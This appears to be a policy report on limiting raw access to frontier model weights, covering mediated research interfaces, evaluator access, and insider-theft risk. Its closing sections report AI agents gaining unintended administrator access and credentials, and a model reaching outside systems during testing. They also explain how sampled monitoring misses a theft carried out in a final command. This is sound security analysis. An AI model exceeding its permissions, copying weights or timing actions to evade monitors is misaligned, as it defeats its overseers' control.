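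Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that would suit such a service, including secure enclaves (another name for trusted execution environments), systems that block exports, functions limited to the agreed evaluation, and accounts that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. They also recommend logging and reviewing sessions, which may conflict with the Code's rule on evaluators' data. For the longer term, they want developers and evaluators to agree on common security practices and share information about incidents, so that real cases can replace some of the expert guesses.

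### What evaluators have received

Outside evaluators have usually had much less access than these proposals describe. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators could often only ask a model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Both periods are much shorter than the Code's 20 business days.

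There are signs that access for outside evaluators is improving. OpenAI told METR, a US organization that measures what AI systems can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some information about tests it could not see, but no way to check them. In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme that gives vetted cybersecurity researchers access to models with relaxed safeguards. The programme does not cover other kinds of evaluation.

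Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart made voluntary testing agreements with developers. Governments can therefore obtain models to test, but this evidence doesn't show how often they get to study the models' internals.

Secure enclaves could let evaluators use deeper methods without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. For example, enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Speed may be a smaller problem than ease of operation, given the benchmarks described earlier.

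The AI Office should soon know more about these arrangements than the public does. Signatories must describe in their reports to the office what access they gave internal and outside evaluators, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

### Developers' objections and the replies

Developers worry that an evaluator may leak what they learn, use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor they also evaluate. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. These measures work best against carelessness and ordinary dishonesty, and less well against a state that has hacked an evaluator's computer. That is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers even when the evaluator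 is trustworthy.

The other objection is that access takes up staff time. Someone has to set it up, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate every agreement from the beginning. A permanent interface would also spread the setup work over many evaluations, though the company would have to maintain and secure it.

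They add that companies often invite outside evaluations that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. These evaluations are weak evidence for deeper access, because most were short and shallow. A company might gladly let an evaluator query a model for a week and still find a month of access to its activations too burdensome.

The AI Act also lets the Commission request access for its own evaluations through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's regulation on these evaluations. A draft of that regulation went further and listed model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model as things the Commission could request, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of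 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

A small evaluation unit could do little with a copy of the weights unless it also had the hardware to run a leading model, and it would have to protect that copy from the same attackers the developer faces. A developer that runs a secure interface for outside evaluators could offer the Commission the same service, while one that has never built an interface may have little to offer between ordinary questions and the weights themselves.

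## Research that mediated interfaces cannot support

Evaluators usually know in advance which tests they want to run, so a developer can prepare an interface for those tests. Researchers who invent new methods are harder to plan for because they may need an operation nobody has thought of yet. Two surveys of published papers give some idea of the access researchers have relied on so far.

### What published research has used

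For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) read 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six of the papers relied solely on API access, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 alignment papers did. The interpretability research most often involved reading or changing activations, while almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model.

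One interviewee said that interpretability research needed "everything", including full access to the model's code, but thought it might one day be done through an API. Another expected that researchers could trace which parts of a model cause an answer without seeing the numbers themselves. NDIF has since made this possible for activation patching.

A larger survey, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covered 557 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. In 258 of them (242 of 516 without duplicates), researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. In many papers, researchers used a model in several ways.

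| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Improving a model's chemistry |
| Examining internals | 27% | Tracing how a model learns from examples in its prompt |
| Compression | 27% | Storing each weight in fewer bits |
| Other modification | 16% | Editing layers so that the model resists jailbreaks |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Training on a large collection of medical texts |
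| Combining models | 8% | Merging a general model with a biology model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Running a model on a phone |

Miller and colleagues reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In all but eight, researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. In the other eight, they fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Miller and colleagues added these eight papers after finding no fine-tuning in their main sample.

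These figures overstate how much research a mediated interface would rule out. Miller and colleagues counted fine-tuning as requiring weights if researchers could not have done it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered only a few settings and limited the size of the training file. One of their examples is SimPO, a method for training a model on people's preferences. Its formula uses only the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so a researcher could write it as a custom loss in Tinker.

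Researchers cannot benchmark hardware through a remote service. To measure how a model runs on a phone, for example, they have to put the weights on the phone.

The surveys also miss research that never happened. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said access was a major factor in which projects academics pursue. Outsiders' access to the internals of closed models was still "highly limited" in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

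### Ten kinds of research under three designs

The table below applies RAND's designs to research on a secret model. The column for certified functions assumes the developer offers functions like those of Tinker and NDIF, which go well beyond RAND's own examples.

| Task | A: certified functions | B: any code, limited output | C: isolated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes. A few functions cover most algorithms | Yes. Training runs on the server and the scores are small | Yes, but seldom worth the trip |
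| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, within the limits of LoRA unless the server offers full fine-tuning | Yes. The new model stays on the server | Yes, but seldom worth the trip |
| Activation probing and steering | Mostly. Established methods use a few access points | Yes. Only accuracies or answers need to leave | Yes. Researchers can also browse raw activations |
| Training feature dictionaries | Partly. Only the types the developer has built in | Yes. The dictionary stays on the server | Yes, if the room has enough computing power |
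| Analysis of weight matrices | No. The functions exist to prevent reading them | Partly. Any analysis can run, but researchers see only small pieces | Yes. Researchers can look at everything |
| Direct weight editing | Partly. The server could apply an edit, but choosing one often requires the weights | Yes. The edited copy stays on the server | Yes |
| New optimizers | No. Each new update rule needs review | Yes. Progress charts are small | Yes, but small models usually suffice |
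| Quantization | Partly. Only formats the developer supports | Yes. Test scores are small | Yes, except for tests on outside devices |
| Performance engineering | No. It depends on new low-level code | Partly. Timings fit, but detailed records may not | Yes, if the room has the same hardware |
| Low-level debugging | No. The engineer may need any number in memory | Partly. A full record of memory would exceed the quota | Yes |

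A quantization method stores weights in fewer bits, and an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The verdicts are judgments based on how the three designs work, since nobody has tested all ten tasks under each design.

Design B does much better than design A here, although both keep the weights on the server. Four obstacles cause most of the difficulties, and they need different remedies.

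### The interface does not offer the operation

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. To build one, researchers calculate how much each number in a later part of the model would change if a number in an earlier part changed slightly. They then average these rates, called Jacobians, over many token positions. RAND's backward function can't supply these Jacobians because it returns gradients only for the model's inputs.

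A developer could certify a function for the Jacobian lens, but it would soon be out of date, because each new version of the lens would need new code and another review. One variant, the R-lens, changed how the backward pass works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then described the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor results.

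The function also couldn't safely return the Jacobians, because in the two-weight network one of them is the second weight itself. A safer function would keep the Jacobians on the server and return only the words the lens produces.

A short list of operations can support many established methods. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, surveyed 20 methods that read or change a model's internals while it runs, and found that eight access points within a layer were enough for all 20.

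One of those access points, attention scores, required new engineering. Some methods use these scores, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. Fast software for running models calculates the scores in small blocks and discards them, so researchers can't retrieve them afterwards. Blum and colleagues wrote a version that keeps the scores above a chosen threshold. Their system added as little as a hundredth of the delay of existing tools for this kind of research.

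Model size has been a similar engineering problem. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model and steers its behaviour while the model is split across several GPUs, without needing to gather the weights or activations in one place.

But a survey covers only methods that already exist. The eight access points also provide activations, so they don't help researchers study the weights.

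### The result is too large to release

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to explain a model by splitting its weights into simple parts. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two simpler matrices, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The first part responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the second to the difference between them. If both inputs are 5, the difference is zero, so a researcher can remove the second part and still get the same output, 20 and 20. Removing it changes the output only when the inputs differ, and from this the researcher can learn what it is for.

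Nobody knows a real model's parts in advance, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses training to find them. The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. To check that the other parts are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of removals that would do the most damage, and trains the parts so that even those removals do little harm.

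A complete set of parts is therefore a copy of the weights, and it can be larger than the original. Each part of an n by n matrix takes 2n numbers to store, and the method allows more than n parts, so together they can take more than twice as much space as the matrix.

Under design B, the researcher could leave the parts on the server and inspect a few at a time. For a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384, one part is about 66 KB at two bytes per number, so the 17 MB monthly share calculated earlier would cover about 260 parts. The researcher could also edit the weights on the server and take out only the edited model's answers. Bushnaq and colleagues made such an edit by hand, changing how a model predicted emotions.

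That model had only 67 million weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai have since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times as large (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026). Developers may soon have to decide how to support this kind of work on their main models.

Feature dictionaries are also too large to export. A sparse autoencoder stores two lists of numbers for every feature. With 16 features for each of 16,384 activations, an autoencoder for a single layer would take up about 17 GB, and exporting it would use more than 80 years of the monthly share.

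Some research tools are altered copies of the model they are used to study. A developer can store these tools on its server if it protects them as carefully as the original weights, but it may not be able to publish them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models. These autoencoders start as copies of the model under study, so releasing the ones for Claude would have meant releasing altered copies of Claude. Other researchers can read about the work on Claude but can't examine the tools.

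### The loop is too slow

Some research depends on many quick attempts. Miller and colleagues describe a 2022 paper that changed how GPT-2 calculates attention so that the model needed less memory and ran faster. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used the improvement.

Engineers who optimize low-level GPU code write a version, time it, look for the slowest step and try again. If every revision had to wait two working days for approval, 20 revisions would take 40 working days. Few engineers could work this way, even though the work doesn't require any secret to leave the server.

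Debugging has the same problem. If a training run fails because a number has become infinite, the engineer has to find where the infinite value first appeared, and each result determines where to look next. Design B would avoid the wait for approval.

Much of this delay comes from how a company organizes its reviews. Automated checks could approve small changes within minutes, and an engineer could do most of the work on a model that isn't secret. Neither remedy helps when the bug appears only in the secret model and the engineer needs to see its internals.

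### Researchers do not yet know what to ask for

Interpretability researchers have changed their minds about what to study. They first examined individual neurons, the simple units inside a layer. Many seemed to respond to unrelated things, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and other tools that learn a new set of features from the activations.

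Some now think the field should return to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

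In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons can describe a model's calculations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence.

If a developer had built a research interface around sparse autoencoders when most of the field preferred them, it might have returned learned features and descriptions of what activates each neuron. Researchers could have used it for years without seeing what the neurons add to the output, and so had no reason to question the approach.

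The developer might also have had a good reason to hide that information. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, which is a column of a weight matrix. A function that returned these lists would reveal the matrix one column at a time. A function that returned only the words each list promotes would reveal much less. A developer could certify that function today, but someone first had to discover that those words were worth asking for.

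The last obstacle matters most for new interpretability work. Once a researcher can describe an experiment, a developer can add the operation, keep the results on the server or speed up the review, but the developer doesn't know what to build while the researcher is still looking for the right experiment.

Design B helps because researchers can write their own code and take out small samples of raw data. An AI agent could also run on the server, search much more data and send out a short report. This is promising, but the agent would have to notice something nobody told it to look for, and the agents in AuditBench often struggled to use noisy output from interpretability tools.

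### Existing research software

Popular debugging and interpretability software could comply with design B or C if researchers ran it on a server with limited output or in an isolated room. RAND concludes that this software fails all three designs because it gives full access to the weights, but the problem is mainly where researchers run it.

Another of RAND's SL3 rules makes this harder. Code that accesses the weights should use as little outside software as possible, and only software that is well established and highly trusted. The rule fits poorly with research tools, which often change quickly and depend on many other packages, and with the freedom that designs B and C offer. A developer would have to decide whether to review each tool or rely on the output limit and isolation to contain it.

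Adapting the tools is therefore mostly engineering work that hasn't been done yet. Design A is the exception, because a program written to read any weight can't work through functions that block that access.

### When a smaller model can stand in

In the Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris judges that performance engineering, experiments on pretraining, new optimizers and perhaps quantization could use small models or early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) instead of the strongest model. He does not test this, and the case is stronger for some of these than for others.

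Performance engineering is the safest example. The time it takes to multiply two matrices depends mainly on their size and number format, so an early checkpoint works as well as the final model, and even random weights would often be enough. One exception is a mixture-of-experts model, because its trained weights determine how evenly the work spreads across the experts, which affects speed.

Optimizer research is a less certain case because a method that helps a small model may help a large one less. Researchers can use small models to discard bad ideas, but someone has to test the best ones at full size. That person needs to see how quickly the error falls, which a server can report without revealing any weights.

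Shlegeris says that quantization research might need the final model. Compression can have different effects on different models, and researchers in the CSET sample often tested their methods on models of several sizes. A small model may be enough to develop a method, but the developer still has to check that the compressed version of its own model works. The server can run this check and return the scores.

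Many researchers already work with small models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. Among the open models of identifiable size, the median had 8 billion weights. This shows that small models are useful or affordable, but not that findings from them apply to larger ones.

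Studying an open model sometimes can't replace studying a closed one, because researchers can't find out how a model does something by studying one that can't do it. An interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that the open models of 2023 struggled with variable binding, in which a user introduces names such as x and y and then keeps using them. The best closed models did this easily.

Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret, though the model's size and training data hadn't changed. If Cammarata is right, researchers drew a general conclusion about neural networks from quirks of a few early ones.

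Methods developed on open models often carry over to closed models better than findings do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned open models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer could try the same method on a closed model, but studying the open models could not reveal whether the closed model has a hidden behaviour of its own.

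Questions about a particular model are becoming more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more time investigating incidents, which often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can't explain what the final model did by studying an early checkpoint, especially if later training caused the behaviour.

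Researchers who need the strongest model do not necessarily need its raw weights. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The autoencoders take activations as input, and a remote service can supply those. Interfaces are least able to support research that needs both the strongest model and unrestricted access to its weights, because substituting another model cannot meet both needs.

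### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Researchers can repeat an experiment years later if they hold a copy of the model, but with a hosted model they depend on the company to keep it available.

Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 percent of these papers relied on at least one version that the company had deprecated, meaning marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent relied on one that it had shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down. Only 14 percent of all mentions of such models gave the exact version.

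Hosted models can disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an experiment that finished on June 11, 2026 and used 15 hosted models. By August 17, ten of them had disappeared.

A company can also change a model without changing its name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that results varied over time by 9 percent for GPT-4, 19 percent for GPT-3.5 and 13 percent for fine-tuned GPT models. Some of this variation may be ordinary randomness, which an outsider can't easily distinguish from a change to the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that records of retired models miss silent updates.

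Still, hosting is only part of the reproducibility problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat research from 69 articles that used OpenAI's services. The researchers could partly reproduce only two. They attribute this largely to problems that also affect other software research. The only cause they found that was specific to language models was the deprecation of models.

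A research interface could offer more stability than a commercial service. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep older models available to researchers after releasing new ones. Storing a terabyte is cheap, while keeping a model loaded on GPUs is expensive, so a developer could store old versions and load them only on request. The server could also attach a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to each result, so that researchers could confirm they were using the same version without access to the weights.

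This requires a lasting commitment from the developer, but no technical breakthrough. If the developer deletes a model, every LoRA trained on it becomes useless. Keeping old versions also adds a security risk, since each one is another set of weights that someone could steal.

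## How many people would still need raw access

Some work on a secret model will still require direct access to the weights, so a developer has to decide how many people may have it. The public figures are rough and don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Who it counts | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | People with access to the weights at the most careful developers in 2024 | Nevo, speaking to Rodriguez and Harris | General impression |
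| 100 | People who may run any code under an output limit | RAND | Recommended cap at SL3 |
| 50 | People who may work with the weights on an isolated network | RAND | Recommended cap at SL3 |
| 20 | People who may copy the weights | RAND | Recommended cap at SL3 |
| "Low tens" | People with authorized access | Some of the experts RAND consulted | Opinion, which other experts rejected |
| 90 percent | Fine-tuning researchers whose scripts run on machines that hold the weights | Shlegeris, for Redwood Research | "Informed guess" |

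Nevo did not name a company or give an exact count, and the figure is now more than two years old. Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that developers in some sense need hundreds of people to have access, including those who develop models, build infrastructure and study model internals. But that describes companies whose staff had no good alternative, so it doesn't show how many people would need access if they had one.

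RAND does not explain how it chose its caps or whether the three groups may overlap. The caps allow 170 people in total if nobody belongs to more than one group, but only 100 if the two smaller groups are part of the largest. Either way, a company could have a much larger research staff, because RAND does not cap how many people may use certified functions. People have to renew their access permissions periodically.

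Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not report how many experts took each side. Its caps fall somewhere between the two views. They allow 20 people to copy the weights, which is in the "low tens", but they allow 100 to run their own code alongside the weights.

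Shlegeris's 90 percent covers only researchers who fine-tune models, so turning it into a headcount requires knowing how many researchers do this. In the same essay, Shlegeris considers a hypothetical case in which only 10 percent of a company's researchers need direct access, and writes that this would be "a big win" because a company can watch a dangerous permission much more closely if people rarely need it.

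### What the trust calculation shows

In Nevo's earlier example, 50 employees each have a 98 percent chance of never stealing the weights, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 64 percent. More generally, if n people act independently and each has a probability p of never stealing the weights, the chance of a theft is 1 − pⁿ.

Nevo considers even the original example too generous, and doubted in the interview that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve 98 percent confidence, because the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and someone might bribe an employee, extort them, or appeal to their ideology. Others might set the confidence level much higher, because most employees never commit a serious crime against their employer. The table shows how much the results depend on that level.

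| People with access | Chance of a theft if each is 98% trustworthy | Chance of a theft if each is 99.9% trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% |

If a company is 99.9 percent confident in each person with access, reducing the number of people from 300 to 20 lowers the chance of a theft from about one in four to one in fifty. At 98 percent confidence, even 20 people leave a one-in-three chance, so the company could not solve the problem only by reducing the number of people.

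The calculation also assumes that anyone who tries to steal the weights will succeed, but an interface can block some attempts. If 50 people have access and each is 98 percent likely not to try, cutting the group to five would lower the chance of a theft to 9.6 percent. An interface that stopped nine out of ten attempts would lower it to 9.5 percent without removing anyone's access. Doing both would lower it to about 1 percent.

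#### People may not act independently

A single flaw can let several people misuse a system at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. People who work together may also share a grievance or persuade one another.

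Shared causes make thefts more likely to happen together. In the extreme case, all 50 people would make the same choice, so the chance of a theft would be 2 percent instead of 64, but any theft would involve all 50. Assuming that people act independently can therefore overstate the chance that anyone steals the weights and understate the chance that several people do. This matters for personal output quotas, which can stop one insider but not a large group.

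The number of people with access also matters less against some outside attacks. If a flaw in the login system lets an attacker take over any authorized account, a company with 20 accounts is about as exposed as one with 300.

#### Nobody knows the real odds

A company can't learn much from its own record about how likely its employees are to steal the weights. If each of 300 employees has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, there is a 74 percent chance of no thefts that year. A year without a theft is therefore likely, but it would also be fairly likely if the staff were somewhat less trustworthy.

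To be 95 percent confident that the risk of theft is no higher than 0.1 percent per person per year, the company would need about 3,000 person-years without one. With 300 people, this would take ten years. The company would also have to be sure it would have noticed a theft.

The chance of a theft also depends on the length of time, which Nevo's example does not specify. If the 99.9 percent applies to each year separately, the chance of a theft over five years is 78 percent with 300 people and about 10 percent with 20.

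Uncertainty about how trustworthy employees are makes the biggest relative difference to the risk for small groups. Suppose a company believes each employee has a 99.9 percent chance of being trustworthy, but sees a 10 percent chance that its screening doesn't work and the figure is only 98 percent for everyone. Accounting for that possibility raises the chance of a theft from 26 to 33 percent for a group of 300, and from 2 to 5 percent for a group of 20. In the smaller group, about two thirds of the risk comes from the possibility that the screening has failed. An output limit would help in that case because it works even if the company has misjudged its employees.

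The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a theft. It gives a strong reason to reduce the number of people with raw access, but it can't identify a safe number.

### An illustrative estimate by role

How many people need raw access depends on the work they do. At an imaginary developer, 300 people can read the weights today. The table below estimates how many of them could not do their jobs through certified functions or a server with limited output. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how such an estimate works.

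| Role | People with access today | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | 180 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Interpretability researchers | 40 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| Performance engineers | 50 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| People who move or serve the weights | 30 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 10 | 36 | 103 |

Most training researchers could use a service like Tinker, especially if it also offered full fine-tuning. In the middle estimate, 5 percent of them would still need raw access, mainly to debug problems that appear only in the secret model. The high estimate, 20 percent, would be more realistic if the service were slow or its operators took weeks to add new functions.

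The share who would still need raw access is hardest to estimate for interpretability researchers, because nobody knows how many of them study the weights directly or are still looking for the right experiment. Estimates range from 10 to 80 percent.

Performance engineers seldom need the final model, for the reasons given earlier, so the middle estimate is 10 percent.

People can move or serve the weights without being able to read them. An engineer can send encrypted weights to a new data centre without having the key, and software can load them there. The people who matter most are those who control the keys or can change that software. The middle estimate assumes that a third of the group can do so.

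The total depends most on the starting number, since "hundreds" could mean 200 people or 900. If every role scaled proportionally, the middle estimate would be 24 people in the smaller company and 108 in the larger one.

The total depends most on the estimate for training researchers. Changing that estimate from low to high, with the other roles at their middle estimates, raises the total from 27 to 63. The same change for interpretability researchers raises it from 28 to 56. Experts disagree more about interpretability, but it has far fewer researchers. A developer that wants to quickly reduce the number of people who need raw access should therefore start with a good training service, even though interpretability is the harder technical problem.

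The middle total of 36 people is 12 percent of the original 300, close to the 10 percent in Shlegeris's hypothetical case. This agreement is weak evidence because the table's assumptions about which research needs the weights come partly from the same essay. If each person has a 99.9 percent chance of being trustworthy, reducing the number with access from 300 to 36 would lower the chance of a theft from 26 to 3.5 percent.

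RAND's caps are 20 people with permission to copy the weights and 50 who use them in an isolated room. If the people who move or serve the weights were allowed to copy them and everyone else used the room, the middle estimate would fit within both caps, with 10 people in the first group and 26 in the second. The high estimate would put exactly 20 people in the first group but 83 in the second, 33 more than RAND allows.

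The company could let people take turns in the room. Each person would have less time to plan and carry out a theft, but all 83 would still have an opportunity. It might be better to find out what the extra people do there and add the most common operations to the interface.

A real developer could replace most of these assumptions with records. It could count how many people in each role opened the weights over three months and ask them which operations they needed. People may open the weights out of habit, so a simple count would probably overstate the need.

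### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety and security rules under the EU Code. OpenAI limits interface access to authorized staff, regularly reviews the access controls, and restricts and monitors the rate of access. Its protections for unreleased weights include approval by more than one person and detailed logs. By default, it runs models in restricted environments that limit outgoing data.

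These are sensible measures, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people are authorized or what the rate limit is. It also doesn't distinguish people who use a hardened interface from those whose scripts can read the weights, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has reduced the second group, as called for in the Code.

OpenAI has changed its arrangements since it wrote the framework. In August 2026, the company said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

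In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan that called for giving its researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Anthropic also intended to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access, limited to as few permissions as possible.

Anthropic had done some of this by February 2026. Besides the second-person approval described earlier, its risk report from that month lists hourly logins for people with privileged cloud accounts and technical controls that prevent anyone from saving the weights outside the company's security perimeter. The list does not mention the research tools from the 2024 plan or the number of people who can request access.

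As noted earlier, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", its term for anyone who has or can request access to those systems. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledges that stopping these people would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

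Taken literally, this definition could include cloud company employees who maintain the machines, even though nobody has authorized them to read the weights. A developer that counted only its own authorized staff would leave them out, so a headcount can be misleading. Whether these employees pose a serious risk depends on how well the hardware protects the weights from someone with physical access to it.

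Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. This is the one number Anthropic has published for internal access, and it lists no maximum number of people who can access the weights among its policy updates.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developer policies and identifies the security of model weights as a common element, which it describes as preventing access by "unauthorized actors". A company could meet that description while authorizing hundreds of people. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, also limits unmonitored access to the weights by the developer's own staff.

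*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, rates security at leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to RAND's SL3. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of insiders from the threats its security covers, since SL3 is meant to stop insiders and removes their direct read access to weights. The companies may meet many other SL3 requirements, but the published documents don't show that they have removed this access.

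### AI agents also use the weights

A limit on how many people have raw access may not cover the AI agents that now write and run much of their code. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security, both with and without a human operator. If an agent works under an employee's login, the access records may show only the employee.

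Suppose the imaginary developer cuts raw access from 300 people to 36, but each of the 36 runs 20 agents. A report that counted only people would show an 88 percent reduction and omit the 720 agents that can now read the weights, possibly more than before the cut.

Nevo's calculation doesn't work well for these agents. If all 720 run on the same model, they may share the same faults, so it would be wrong to count each one as an independent employee. Each new task can also put an agent in a situation that nobody tested. If every agent does ten tasks a day for 250 days, they complete 1.8 million tasks in a year. If we assume, for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance per task that an agent copies the weights somewhere it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such copy in a year is about 83 percent. Reliability that sounds excellent for one task may not be enough for a year's work.

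Agents can also weaken the rule that two people must approve access. If one agent can submit a request under an employee's login and another can approve it under a colleague's, the same model may be both requesting and approving access. A physical security key helps because a person has to use it, but an agent may then be able to work in the session that the person opened. A 10-gigabit connection can copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes, well within Anthropic's one-hour limit, so the company would still need controls on where the data can go.

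#### Monitoring what agents do

Anthropic uses an AI supervisor to look for harmful actions by its coding agents. As of February 2026, the supervisor checked at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic reports that the supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in an early test.

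The 91 percent applies only when the supervisor looks at the attack. If it checks a random tenth of actions and the theft is the last action in a session, it catches the theft only about 9 percent of the time. An earlier action is easier to catch because each check covers everything the agent has done in the session so far. If 30 more actions follow the theft, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one check includes it. Monitoring at this rate is much better at finding a long, complicated theft than one that ends with a single command.

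An earlier risk update from Anthropic listed wider monitoring as a goal. In the summer, the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), notes that the company also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. These gaps matter more than the average coverage if the clusters without full monitoring hold the weights.

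#### Permissions for agents

Agents sometimes get access that nobody meant to give them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI, describes agents that gained administrator access to internal OpenAI systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that reached real computer systems because of a mistake in the test setup. Neither source reports that an agent copied model weights. But an agent that can read stored credentials may be able to use any permission attached to them, so a list of authorized users will not show everything the agent can reach.

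METR's template recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for their work once models become capable of serious sabotage. It also calls for security that can stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. This would mean giving each agent its own identity and fewer permissions than the employee who started it has. An employee with raw access could then use an agent to write code or analyse results without letting the agent open the weights.

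Agents may be easier to move to a mediated interface than people. The developer chooses an agent's tools, and the agent can write the extra code that an inconvenient interface requires. But agents also allow many more experiments, including unusual ones that the interface doesn't support. Shlegeris writes in the Redwood Research essay that it is unclear how the need for direct access will change as research labour grows.

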